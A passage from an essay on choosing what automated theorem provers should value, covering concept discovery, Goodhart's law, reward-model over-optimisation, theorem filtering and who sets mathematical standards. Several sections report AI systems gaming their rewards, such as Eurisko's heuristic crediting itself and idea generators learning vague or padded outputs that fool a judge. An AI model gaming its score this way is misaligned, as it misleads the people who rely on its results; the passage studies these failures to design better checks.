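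This is decent evidence for Lakatos's view that proof helps to shape concepts, but weaker evidence that the system discovered homology. Its developers supplied the ranks and nullities, and b₁ is one nullity minus one rank. The system never named b₁ or set it aside for reuse. The formula for b₁ was among 522 different building blocks and appeared in roughly 23 of the system's 410 statements. People who already knew homology picked it out, which an open-ended prover would have to do itself.

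### Can a language model supply new premises?

Some researchers doubt that language models can choose definitions. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises, induction is finding a general rule in many cases, and abduction is proposing a new premise that would explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

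Zahavy's example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory had only one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that a system built to compress data would have had almost nothing to fix. Einstein instead imagined a person in an accelerating lift, noticed that acceleration would feel exactly like gravity, and took the two to be the same. Zahavy concludes that such a leap needs a simulated physical world, which text alone doesn't provide.

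Critics have mostly disputed that physical experience is necessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. They say a mathematical absurdity drove him to this, since classical physics predicted that a hot object would emit infinite energy. Their history is doubtful, because Planck was mainly trying to explain new measurements, but he didn't need to imagine a bodily sensation in either version. They also report Farmer's objection that some abduction consists of recognising two separately developed structures as the same. Poincaré's discovery about Fuchsian functions fits that description well. Balani and Panda still think that language models can't make the leap, but their reason is that a wrong belief has no consequences for the model.

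*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) made one part of the question testable. A model has to fill in a hidden set, and the obvious answer is a set with one element. Extra conditions then limit the set to three elements and require an operation that moves at least one element, undoes itself when repeated and leaves one marked element in place. The only solution has three elements, two of which swap places. On a family of such puzzles, three leading models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions and the correct one in 159 of 162 trials with them. The models therefore readily abandon a default answer when they are given conditions that rule it out, but Einstein had to come up with such conditions himself.

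Zahavy limits the proposal about simulation to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. Producing a new definition in mathematics is also trivial, since FERMAT's nine rules can do it endlessly without a language model. The only doubt left from Zahavy's argument is whether models can tell which new definitions matter.

Results from late 2026 partly support that doubt. The developers of the homology system gave five language models its data on spheres and tori, as rows of eight unlabelled numbers, and asked for an interesting formula. All five had met homology many times in training. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it in 12 of 60 attempts across six differently worded prompts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. When a seventh prompt mentioned "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. Astra often found a formula that described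 every row exactly, which was excellent compression but did not identify what the numbers represented. The prompts never asked for that, though, so an exact formula was a reasonable answer.

The record in research is similar. Gangloff notes that, in hindsight, the ideas behind the unit distance counterexample were all in the literature already. The 30 November 2026 version of the homology paper says that no AI has yet produced by itself a concept as clear and significant as homology or a group. That is good evidence about what models have done so far, but it doesn't show that they can't do more; people also took decades to see how useful the group concept could be.

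### Keeping definitions on trial

Since nobody can judge a definition well when it is new, Gangloff suggests that a prover keep it provisionally, use it to state and prove results, and judge it by that use. A designer then has to decide what counts as use and how long to wait before judging the definition.

One way to score a definition is to count how often it helps to prove statements that don't mention it. The concept of a group would score well. For example, the theorem that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree is about polynomials, but its standard proof relies on groups. Counting every use would also reward trivial definitions, because a prover can generate endless theorems about numbers that contain the digit 7. That property would almost never help to prove a theorem about anything else. To discourage pointless detours, the designer can have the prover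 try the same statement again without the definition, and discount the use if the new proof is about as short.

The wait before pruning a definition should be measured in attempted statements from its area, since a prover may not work on a subject for weeks. Suppose a good definition would help with one in every 100 such statements. The probability that it helps with none of the first 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so pruning then would discard many good definitions. After 300 attempts, the probability is about 5%. A reasonable rule is to prune a definition that has no counted use after 300 attempts, and to wait longer if rarer successes would still justify keeping it. A definition should also be kept if a successful one depends on it, as the definition of primes depends on divisibility.

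The prover can prune a definition by moving it to an archive instead of deleting it, and stop combining it with others. Fewer active definitions mean far fewer pairs to combine, which would help with the crowding that FERMAT ran into when it reached the primes. If proofs later keep failing at the same step, the prover can search the archive for a definition that deals with that step.

This rule still relies on a good supply of statements to prove. If the prover chooses the statements and begins to favor facts about digits, the definition "contains the digit 7" may start to help prove statements about "contains the digits 77", and the rule will keep it. The statements used to judge a definition should therefore come from people's questions, or from a selection that the prover can't influence.

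## Testing a specification before relying on it

A score can pick out Mathlib's main results fairly well and still be a poor target for a prover. Gangloff tested scores on theorems that people had written for other reasons. An open-ended prover searches for whatever scores highest, so it soon reaches statements that nobody would have written, where the score is untested.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the ratio of proof length to statement length can fail in all four.

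Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. A theorem can have a high ratio because it is deep or because the prover missed a short proof, and missed proofs will be overrepresented among the highest ratios. Suppose that a score is the sum of a theorem's value and an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A theorem's expected value is then half its score, so a theorem that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. The top-scoring theorem still has the highest expected value, but its actual value is probably lower than its score.

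In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Ordinary theorems with a higher ratio are more likely to be main results, but at extreme ratios a prover finds curiosities such as Pudlák's theorems that 0 = 1 has no short proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than noise.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing the quality it is supposed to indicate. A substantial theorem often needs a long proof, but padding a proof doesn't make the theorem more substantial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

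Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. A conjecturer that earns reward for high ratios can define a single word to stand for a million sums. Eurisko's heuristic H59 raised its own Worth by adding itself to lists of discoverers. The agent doesn't need to intend deception, because training reinforces whatever earns reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a measure too hard can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. With the normal errors above, a higher score always means a higher expected value. But suppose that one theorem in 10,000, good or bad, contains a trick that adds 20 to its score. Among a million theorems, about 100 have the trick, and they fill the top 100 places. Choosing those 100 is no better than choosing at random,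 and is worse if the trick also makes a theorem clumsier.

Other errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors even help. A system that often produces mediocre outputs can get stuck on them, so scoring them too low can push it towards better ones. Underrating routine lemmas might have the same effect on a prover.

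### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model learns to predict people's preferences and then supplies the reward for training another system. In reward over-optimisation, the system's score keeps rising while its real quality stops improving and eventually falls.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

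A judge that is more accurate on fixed examples isn't necessarily better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit users' votes for short stories and used its verdicts as the standard. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on fixed pairs of human stories. But when the small judges were used to train story-writing models, the ones that answered immediately produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings.

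Raychev and colleagues also saved versions of one reasoning judge as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than the final version. A writer could earn high ratings despite losing variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a writer's best-rated version had the same opening line.

These comparisons depend on the large judge, which is also a language model. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it found no clear difference, choosing 42 stories from writers trained by judges that answered at once. The two kinds of small judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference the large judge found. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a judge for a prover by its accuracy on Mathlib alone. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that during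 training, a reward model scores only what the current system produces, so its accuracy on other material can mislead.

### Filtering a million theorems

When valuable theorems are rare, they are hard to pick out even with a score that search doesn't distort. Suppose a prover has a million correct theorems, 100 of them valuable, and a score with an AUROC of 0.78, close to Gangloff's figure for main results. Assume the scores of trivial and valuable theorems follow normal distributions with the same variance.

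1. **Find the distance between the two averages.** Measure scores in standard deviations, with the trivial average at 0 and the valuable average at d. The difference between a random valuable score and a random trivial one has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since Φ(0.772) = 0.78, d = 0.772 × √2 ≈ 1.09.
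2. **Set the cut-off.** A cut-off of 2.33 passes 1% of the trivia, or about 10,000 of the 999,900 trivial theorems.
3. **Count the valuable theorems above it.** The cut-off is 2.33 − 1.09 = 1.24 standard deviations above the valuable average. About 11% of a normal distribution lies that far above its average, so 11 of the 100 valuable theorems pass.

About one theorem in every 900 on the resulting list would be valuable, and readers would never see the other 89 valuable theorems. The table shows what other filters would keep under the same assumptions.

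| Filter | Trivia passed | Valuable theorems kept |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.78 | 10,000 | 11 |
| AUROC 0.78, stricter cut-off | 100 | 0.4 |
| Two independent scores of 0.78, added together | 10,000 | 22 |
| Two independent scores of 0.78, each passing 1% of trivia | 100 | 1 |
| AUROC 0.95 | 10,000 | 50 |
| AUROC 0.99, stricter cut-off | 100 | 33 |

A stricter cut-off alone mainly leaves the list nearly empty. A second score helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first score's, but real scores tend to share errors. Under the same normal assumptions, Gangloff's features and judge model would reach a combined AUROC of 0.85 on main results if their errors were independent. They actually reached 0.81, which would keep about 14 valuable theorems instead of 11.

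Human readers are another filter. At one theorem a minute, reading the list of 10,000 would take about 170 hours. If readers recognised 90% of the valuable theorems and kept 1% of the trivial ones, they would keep 10 valuable theorems and 100 trivial ones. Reading a small sample is less useful for finding valuable theorems, since a random sample of 200 has about an 80% chance of containing none.

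Improving the conjecturer can help as much as improving the filter. If 1,000 of the million theorems were valuable, the original score would keep about 110 of them, along with the same amount of trivia.

The figure of 11 could be too high or too low, because real trivia may be easier or harder to recognise than the Mathlib lemmas behind Gangloff's AUROC. The calculation also assumes that the prover hasn't optimised the score. If it had, more trivia would probably score above the cut-off.

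### Five tests

A designer can run these tests roughly in order of cost, and repeat the cheaper ones as the prover runs.

| Test | What a good result shows | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | The system can reach ideas that people value | More and more output for each known result, much of it near-duplicates |
| Later selections | The score works without hindsight | The score still works on human theorems, but the prover's top results have much longer statements |
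| Blind comparison | Experts prefer what the system selects | Scores rise while experts' ratings fall |
| Close variants | The score responds to content | Padded versions outscore the originals |
| Later use | Other people can do something with the results | Nearly all uses come from the prover's own theorems |

A rediscovery test is most informative when a system fails it, because success with known results, such as FERMAT's textbook items, is only weak evidence of success with new ones. If the system includes a language model, the answers may also have been in its training data. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) reduced this problem by using papers published after its model's training data ended, though earlier papers may still have contained most of a later paper's idea.

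Salimi and colleagues used rediscovery as a reward as well as a test. Their system proposes an answer to a research question and earns a point if the answer matches the method in a published paper. They chose this reward because language models are better at recognising similarity than novelty. But an equally good idea earns nothing if nobody has published it.

Predicting later selections is a stricter test because the choices come after the information used to fit the score. In Gangloff's test on curated lists, the typical later addition ranked at the 87th to 89th percentile of the unlisted theorems. That is good evidence of a real signal, though more than a tenth of the unlisted theorems ranked above the typical addition. The features and the judge also improved predictions of which results later papers would cite, raising the AUROC by 0.025 over a prediction from the original authors'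 choices. But people had written all the theorems in these tests, so the tests can't show how the score would rank a prover's output.

That output can be included in a blind comparison, in which experts see pairs of theorems in random order without knowing which the system selected. Some pairs should include a published theorem or a random output of the prover, to check that the experts can tell good from bad. The main limit is usually the number of comparisons. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained systems to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. One PhD student preferred the system's idea to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and another did in 17 of 30. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives at least 19 heads about 10% of the time and at least 17 about 29% of the time, so these results are only weak evidence of a preference. If experts prefer the system's choice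 60% of the time, a test needs about 200 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that preference.

A designer can use close variants to test whether a score can tell a theorem from a special case or a weaker version of it. Gangloff's features did little better than chance on this test without leaked context. A designer can also test the score for known tricks. For example, adding an unnecessary assumption to a theorem, adding "or 0 = 1" to its conclusion or padding its proof should never raise the theorem's score. A program can run thousands of such checks overnight, but it can test only for tricks that somebody has thought of.

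Later use takes the longest to observe, and it can overturn experts' first impressions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea about language models. A language model wrote 24 of the ideas and experts wrote 19. Reviewers didn't know which were which, either before or after the work.

| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
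|---|---|---|
| Expected or actual effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall quality, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall quality, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone carried them out. Afterwards they scored lower, though with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Si and colleagues also found that scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the gap may have changed. A theorem differs from a research idea because a proof checker has already confirmed that it is correct. But its usefulness is still a prediction until somebody tries to use it, so a blind rating of a theorem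 could be wrong in the same way.

### Limiting the damage

Gu and colleagues' reward combines a score for one researcher's taste with penalties for five faults, such as repeating earlier work, and for excessive length or the wrong format. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored for taste, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. In one version, the taste score predicts the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model. With Terra as the judge, the full system beat a version without the five fault penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. Training on predicted preferences with only the length and format penalties therefore produced ideas that Terra usually rejected in favor of the full system's. The full system also won 51 of 76 comparisons against a version without the taste score and 45 of 76 against one without the neutral rewriting, though the last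 result could be due to chance.

In theorem proving, the Guide of Bailey and colleagues similarly kept conjectures from filling up with "or" clauses. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* proposes a measure of diversity for the same kind of problem. The measure compares how random walks spread from neighbouring theorems in a network, and the conjecturer favours theorems that would make its output more varied.

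Salimi and colleagues tried to make the judge harder to fool. During training, their idea generator learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague or full of irrelevant detail. It also learned to leave out the central idea, which the judge then filled in and rewarded as a match. They collected 177 outputs from several training runs, had seven experts label them, and tested each new judge on this set. Of the ideas rewarded by a single judge, 15% didn't deserve it, compared with none when several models debated before deciding.

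That is a good way to develop a judge, but 177 examples can't rule out rare errors. Even if all 177 had been bad ideas, a judge that wrongly accepts 1.7% of bad ideas would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. At that rate, it would let through about 17,000 of a million trivial theorems.

A designer can limit optimisation by stopping training early, or by having a fixed prover write several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well the model works for this kind of selection. Results after full training also depended on whether the reward model and the system it trained came from the same model family.

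Stopping training early can prevent large losses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the writer's Elo rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. But they couldn't find the peak using the small judge that supplied the reward, so they needed the large judge. For a prover, human experts would have to find the peak.

Too much restraint also hurts results. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept a writer close to its original behaviour, and the large judge rated the stories from the loosest setting they tried as the best. Terra also preferred Gu and colleagues' trained system in 60 of 76 comparisons with an untrained one that chose the best of eight ideas. Finding the right amount of optimisation therefore requires testing, because a fixed rule could stop too early or too late.

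*Uncertainty about the measure.* A designer can use several judges instead of one and treat their disagreement as a warning. Suppose three judges give one theorem 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, but its score is much less certain. It is a good candidate for a human reader, and rejecting it automatically would be a mistake, because unusual work also divides opinion.

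Agreement between language models that act as judges can give false confidence. Gu and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by Gemini 3.7 Flash and another on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each reward model predicted the other language model's preferences about 91% of the time. The one trained on Haiku's ratings predicted one PhD student's preferences only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while a reward model trained on the student's own ratings reached 80%. Mishra and colleagues found that adding models to their pool of four tended to make the pool's ratings match the spread of human ratings less well, probably because models from the same family give similar ratings.

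One way to test a specification is to sample human judgments regularly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. Much of the evidence from research ideas lacks this human check. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) and *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describe systems that learned to propose ideas with higher predicted impact, but language models judged the results. These judges could share the errors of the reward the systems optimised.

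Most of the sample should come from the prover's highest-scoring recent results, because errors that raise the score collect there. A smaller part should come from results rejected for low scores, to look for kinds of theorem the score undervalues. Experts should also re-rate some results from earlier samples without knowing their age. If the old results keep their ratings but the new ones are rated lower, the prover has probably drifted. If both are rated lower, the experts' standards may have changed.

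## Who sets the standard, and how it changes

When experts rate a theorem lower than they did two years ago, they may have corrected a mistake or just changed their taste. If theorems have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, ratings are noisy measurements of it, and a good specification could be more accurate than the experts who gave the ratings. Otherwise a specification can only match the ratings, and a designer has to choose whose to use and from which year.

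In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) separates the question of what mathematical research is for from the question of what AI can do. Stronger provers have made the first question more urgent, but they don't settle it.

### Value that people assign

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that theorems matter because people value them, since all theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use. For decades mathematicians could mostly avoid saying so, because a proof of a famously hard theorem clearly counted as good work. Now that machines can supply such proofs, people have to say openly which questions they care about. Braverman accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate, but holds that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

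Critics accuse mathematicians of unfairly changing their standards when they stop admiring what machines can do. Braverman replies that changing them is part of the job. If someone invented alchemy, the price of gold would quickly collapse, and nobody would blame the appraisers. The comparison works well for the rewards people get for finding proofs. It is less helpful for choosing theorems, because number theorists would need Euclid's theorem however easy it was to prove, just as cheap gold would still conduct electricity.

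A harder problem for Braverman is that people can be wrong about value by their own later standards. Lenat thought AM's work on numbers with unusually many divisors was a waste of time, then learned that Ramanujan had studied them. That looks like a correction, not just a new preference. Braverman could answer that value is whatever the community would assign after enough thought, but that would make today's ratings only evidence of value, and a machine might predict the eventual judgment better than the community can now. Predicting what people will value doesn't decide it for them, and a specification needs only the prediction, provided that people can overrule it.

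### Looking for a fact to match

Barkeshli and colleagues hope to find structural measures that single out human mathematics, but they accept that some importance comes from people. A statement that mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries becomes important partly for that reason, and its place in the network of proofs wouldn't show this.

They also ask whether human mathematics is heading towards some ideal form, and whether there is only one. Two groups of mathematicians who couldn't communicate, but could each consult an oracle with access to everything provable, would both learn quickly. They might build similar bodies of mathematics or diverge forever. Convergence would be good evidence of a standard independent of either group. If they diverged, a prover trained on one group's choices would produce mathematics that seemed strange to the other.

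The closest evidence for a universal standard is the agreement among the groups of people who single out theorems in Mathlib. They learned from many of the same textbooks, so their agreement could come from a shared education. A better test would use several AI systems that start from axioms alone, with no human texts. If they independently defined prime numbers and groups and kept using them, the case would be much stronger. Minimo started this way, but it couldn't write definitions.

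Even a universal standard might have no sharp boundary. Suppose every whole number is either interesting or dull. The smallest dull number would then be interesting because it is the smallest, a contradiction. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that interest must fade gradually, so they would give statements weights instead of sorting them into two sets. This is another reason to distrust models that treat every theorem as either valuable or worthless.

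People would also have to trust a structural measure. If it ranked Pudlák's theorems about long proofs highest, mathematicians would reject it rather than change their taste. So their judgement would still be the test, at least at first. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that if the search for such measures fails, mathematics may be more like art or engineering, and an AI would have to understand people before it could discover mathematics they value.

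### Understanding first

The 25 Fields medallists whose declaration Tao published put human understanding first. They say that solving a famous problem used to start a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, which ideally ended in a textbook for students. They complain that AI solutions often come out in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work. They ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to address this urgently. They propose no specific rules, so a designer who adopts their goal would still need a way to measure it.

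In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) sees no consensus among mathematicians about their goals. Litt's own are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to produce high-quality mathematicians. Litt admits that these goals are circular, because the mathematical community defines quality, and adds that its definition has changed dramatically over time. Litt also imagines a machine that knows what people find interesting, answers their most pressing questions, asks new ones and explains everything beautifully. It still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, because people would have to do the learning. A prover could therefore match mathematicians' taste perfectly without achieving the goal of human understanding.

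Existing rewards may also be a bad guide to what improves understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from his own unpublished work that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework that could express it. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture about certain symmetry groups. Settling the conjecture made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. He says the profession gives mathematicians no credit for definitions and penalizes them for exposition. A system that learned from prizes and job offers would learn to give definitions and exposition the same low value.

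Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects to ranking understanding above solving problems. He sees mathematicians as lying on a spectrum from problem-solvers to theory-builders, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by taking differences between neighbouring cubes, then differences of those differences:

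$$1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125 \;\to\; 7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61 \;\to\; 12,\ 18,\ 24 \;\to\; 6,\ 6$$

He noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3! = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem and was already well known, but it helped him understand difference sequences when he met them later. He would have lost most of that benefit if a prover had given him the answer. For some readers, a prover's most valuable output is a well-chosen question without the answer.

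Proofs and Prompts published two further replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that a truth can be useful before anyone understands it. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results but notes that universities have spent decades rewarding papers. He also asks why anyone should assume that machines will get very good at proofs and stay bad at understanding.

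Doğan's first point is a reason to change the rewards. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that proofs of open problems have had. This is sensible for people but risky as a reward for a prover, because readers can find a fluent explanation clear and still be unable to use it. It would be safer to base the reward on whether readers can solve a new problem after reading the explanation.

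### Machines that ask the questions

Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who also didn't sign the declaration, predicted at the end of a lecture in July 2026 that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman (2026) reports the lecture in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and strongly disagrees with it.

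Klainerman mainly objects to Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system. He says it looks closed only if its purpose is to settle famous problems in established fields, where the concepts and methods already exist. New fields have often come from outside mathematics, especially from physics. He also contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained such results through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. A prover that stopped once it had an answer would have stopped at Abel's proof and missed Galois's theory, which transformed algebra.

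This is a good reason not to infer Tsimerman's prediction from the recent run of solved problems, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, since a machine can study physics too. Litt advises against building a profession around whatever machines still do badly, because universities adapt much more slowly than models improve.

Tsimerman's prediction concerns who will do the work. Even if he is right, people will still need a standard, because calling a definition insightful means judging it by one. Klainerman's rule is that researchers should set the goals and judge the significance of the results. People could follow that rule even if machines proposed every conjecture.

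### Taste that responds to the output

Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts two models of progress. In the checklist model, progress means settling a list of major problems. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and people keep renegotiating its direction as their purposes and experience change. A fixed specification suits the first model but will go out of date under the second.

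In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) imagine a system that accurately predicts which definitions and theorems mathematicians would find interesting. Without feedback, it extrapolates from the taste of one group at one time, although mathematicians' interests today differ from those of fifty or a hundred years ago. Nobody knows how quickly such a system would become outdated. Gangloff found that authors' habits had barely changed in about a decade, but machines wrote very little mathematics for most of that time.

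Weatherall and Wolfson then consider a case where people give the machine continuing feedback. Mathematicians read its results and become interested in new topics, the machine turns to those topics, and its next results change their interests again. Weatherall and Wolfson think something would still be missing, because the machine would have chosen its theorems for the wrong reasons. They think new ideas should grow out of a deeper understanding of old ones.

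Their reply to a reviewer weakens this objection by accepting that a machine's proof contributes to mathematics if it stimulates people as another mathematician's work does. If a proof can do that, the reasons behind it seem to matter little. A more serious worry about the feedback is that people may end up following the machine.

### A loop made of citations

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking citations to measure how much people use the concepts an AI discovers. Suppose a system starts by writing equal numbers of papers about knots and graphs, and readers slightly prefer knots, so a knot paper gets 10% more citations than a graph paper. Each year, the system divides its papers between the two subjects in proportion to the citations each received the year before.

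In the second year it writes 1.1 knot papers for every graph paper. Each knot paper still gets 1.1 times as many citations as a graph paper, so knot papers now get 1.21 times as many in total. This ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 every year.

| Updates | Knot papers, learning from total citations | Knot papers, learning from citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
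| 50 | 99% | 52% |

In the middle column, graphs almost disappear although the readers' taste never changed. This happens because citation counts depend on how many papers the system produced on each topic, as well as on what readers prefer. Dividing citations by the number of papers fixes this.

The fix no longer works if reading changes the readers. People who have spent years on knots know the techniques, so they find knot papers easier to use. Let w be the readers' preference ratio, which the corrected system copies in its next batch of papers. Suppose that the new batch then shifts their preference to

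$$w_{\text{new}} = 1.1 \times w^{\,h}$$

where h measures the strength of habit. With h = 0 the ratio stays at 1.1. With h between 0 and 1 it settles at 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − h), which is 1.21 for h = 0.5 and about 2.6 for h = 0.9. In the last case 72% of the papers are about knots, and readers sincerely prefer them by 2.6 to 1. A survey would find that the system was giving readers exactly what they wanted. If h is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit.

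Such a change isn't necessarily bad, because readers may have discovered good reasons to like knots. A designer can test this by giving a randomly chosen group of readers equal numbers of papers on both subjects. If they also come to prefer knots strongly, that is some evidence in favour of knots. If their preference stays near 1.1, the other readers' stronger preference came from exposure.

Suppose that machine-written papers supply 90% of all citations, after correcting for the number of papers, and repeat the previous year's overall proportions. If people's own share of citations to knots drops from 50% to 20%, the combined share moves only a tenth of the way toward 20% each year. After ten years it is still about 30%. Even an adaptive system can therefore lag far behind its readers unless it counts human citations separately, which is difficult when people use AI to write their papers.

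Judging theorems by what machines can't yet do would create another moving standard. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving a paper no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce. This may be a fair way to assess a person's contribution, but it would be self-defeating as a prover's specification, because any theorem the prover could prove would lose its value as soon as the prover became a standard tool.

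### One standard or several

Given the range of goals that Gowers and Litt describe, a single score is likely to favour results that no group finds exciting. Suppose problem-solvers, theory-builders and scientists rate one theorem 9, 3 and 3 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average, but the problem-solvers may consider the first the best result of the year. Braverman would let each group argue its case and have the community decide how to combine their views.

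Separate standards take more reading time. If each of five standards lets through 1% of a million trivial theorems, readers could face up to 50,000 of them, instead of 10,000 with a single standard. A designer can limit the reading by giving each group a fixed number of places in the report and letting it choose how to fill them.

### Who may revise it

Mathematicians have recently tried several ways of writing a shared statement. The Fields medallists drafted theirs in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came from a workshop, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. One participant told Scientific American that no other text so short had involved so much debate. Brune and van Erven (2026) published *AIM 2027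 Vision for the Netherlands* as a numbered draft on 27 November 2026 and promised to revise it after a workshop a week later.

The numbered draft is the best model for a specification because people can see which version selected a given theorem, object to a particular clause, and know when the next revision is due. Signatures show how many people agree with a text but give a designer little guidance on what to change.

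Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic showed why the system shouldn't be able to revise the standard. A company that sells the prover shouldn't have sole control either. Doğan notes that AI companies have commercial aims and that there was never much reason to expect those aims to match mathematicians'. Brune and van Erven say that humans must continue to judge a result's value, but that doesn't settle which humans should do it.

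### How much people must read

Braverman estimates that the academic mathematics research community in the United States has roughly 8,000 people. If each spent two hours a week for 50 weeks judging machine-made theorems, and each judgement took four hours, they would make 200,000 judgements a year, enough for about 67,000 theorems with three readers each. Li and colleagues imagine a system that certifies 100,000 statements a day, which is more than these mathematicians could judge in a year.

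People therefore can't read everything, and Nguyen's point about undigested theorems suggests that they don't need to. They need to read everything the system reports as important, and enough of the rest to check the selection. A designer can use the available reading hours to set the number of theorems to report, and archive the others. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to take on more of the work of interpreting and synthesising what AI produces, which would raise the number of theorems a system could report.

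The readers also have to keep doing mathematics. Braverman argues that a community is a credible reference point only while many of its members are active, and people who only rate a machine's output may gradually lose the experience that made their ratings valuable.

### Recording disagreement

A specification should keep each rating separate, with the date, the rater's field, the version of the standard and a reason. For example, a problem-solver might give OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes result full marks for settling a famous question. Klainerman calls it technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids, partly because the solutions it constructs are probably highly unstable. Averaging the two ratings would make the result look mediocre, which neither of them believes. Recording Klainerman's reason also lets mathematicians test it. If someone proves that the solutions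 are stable, the designer can find every rating that relied on their instability and ask those raters to reconsider.
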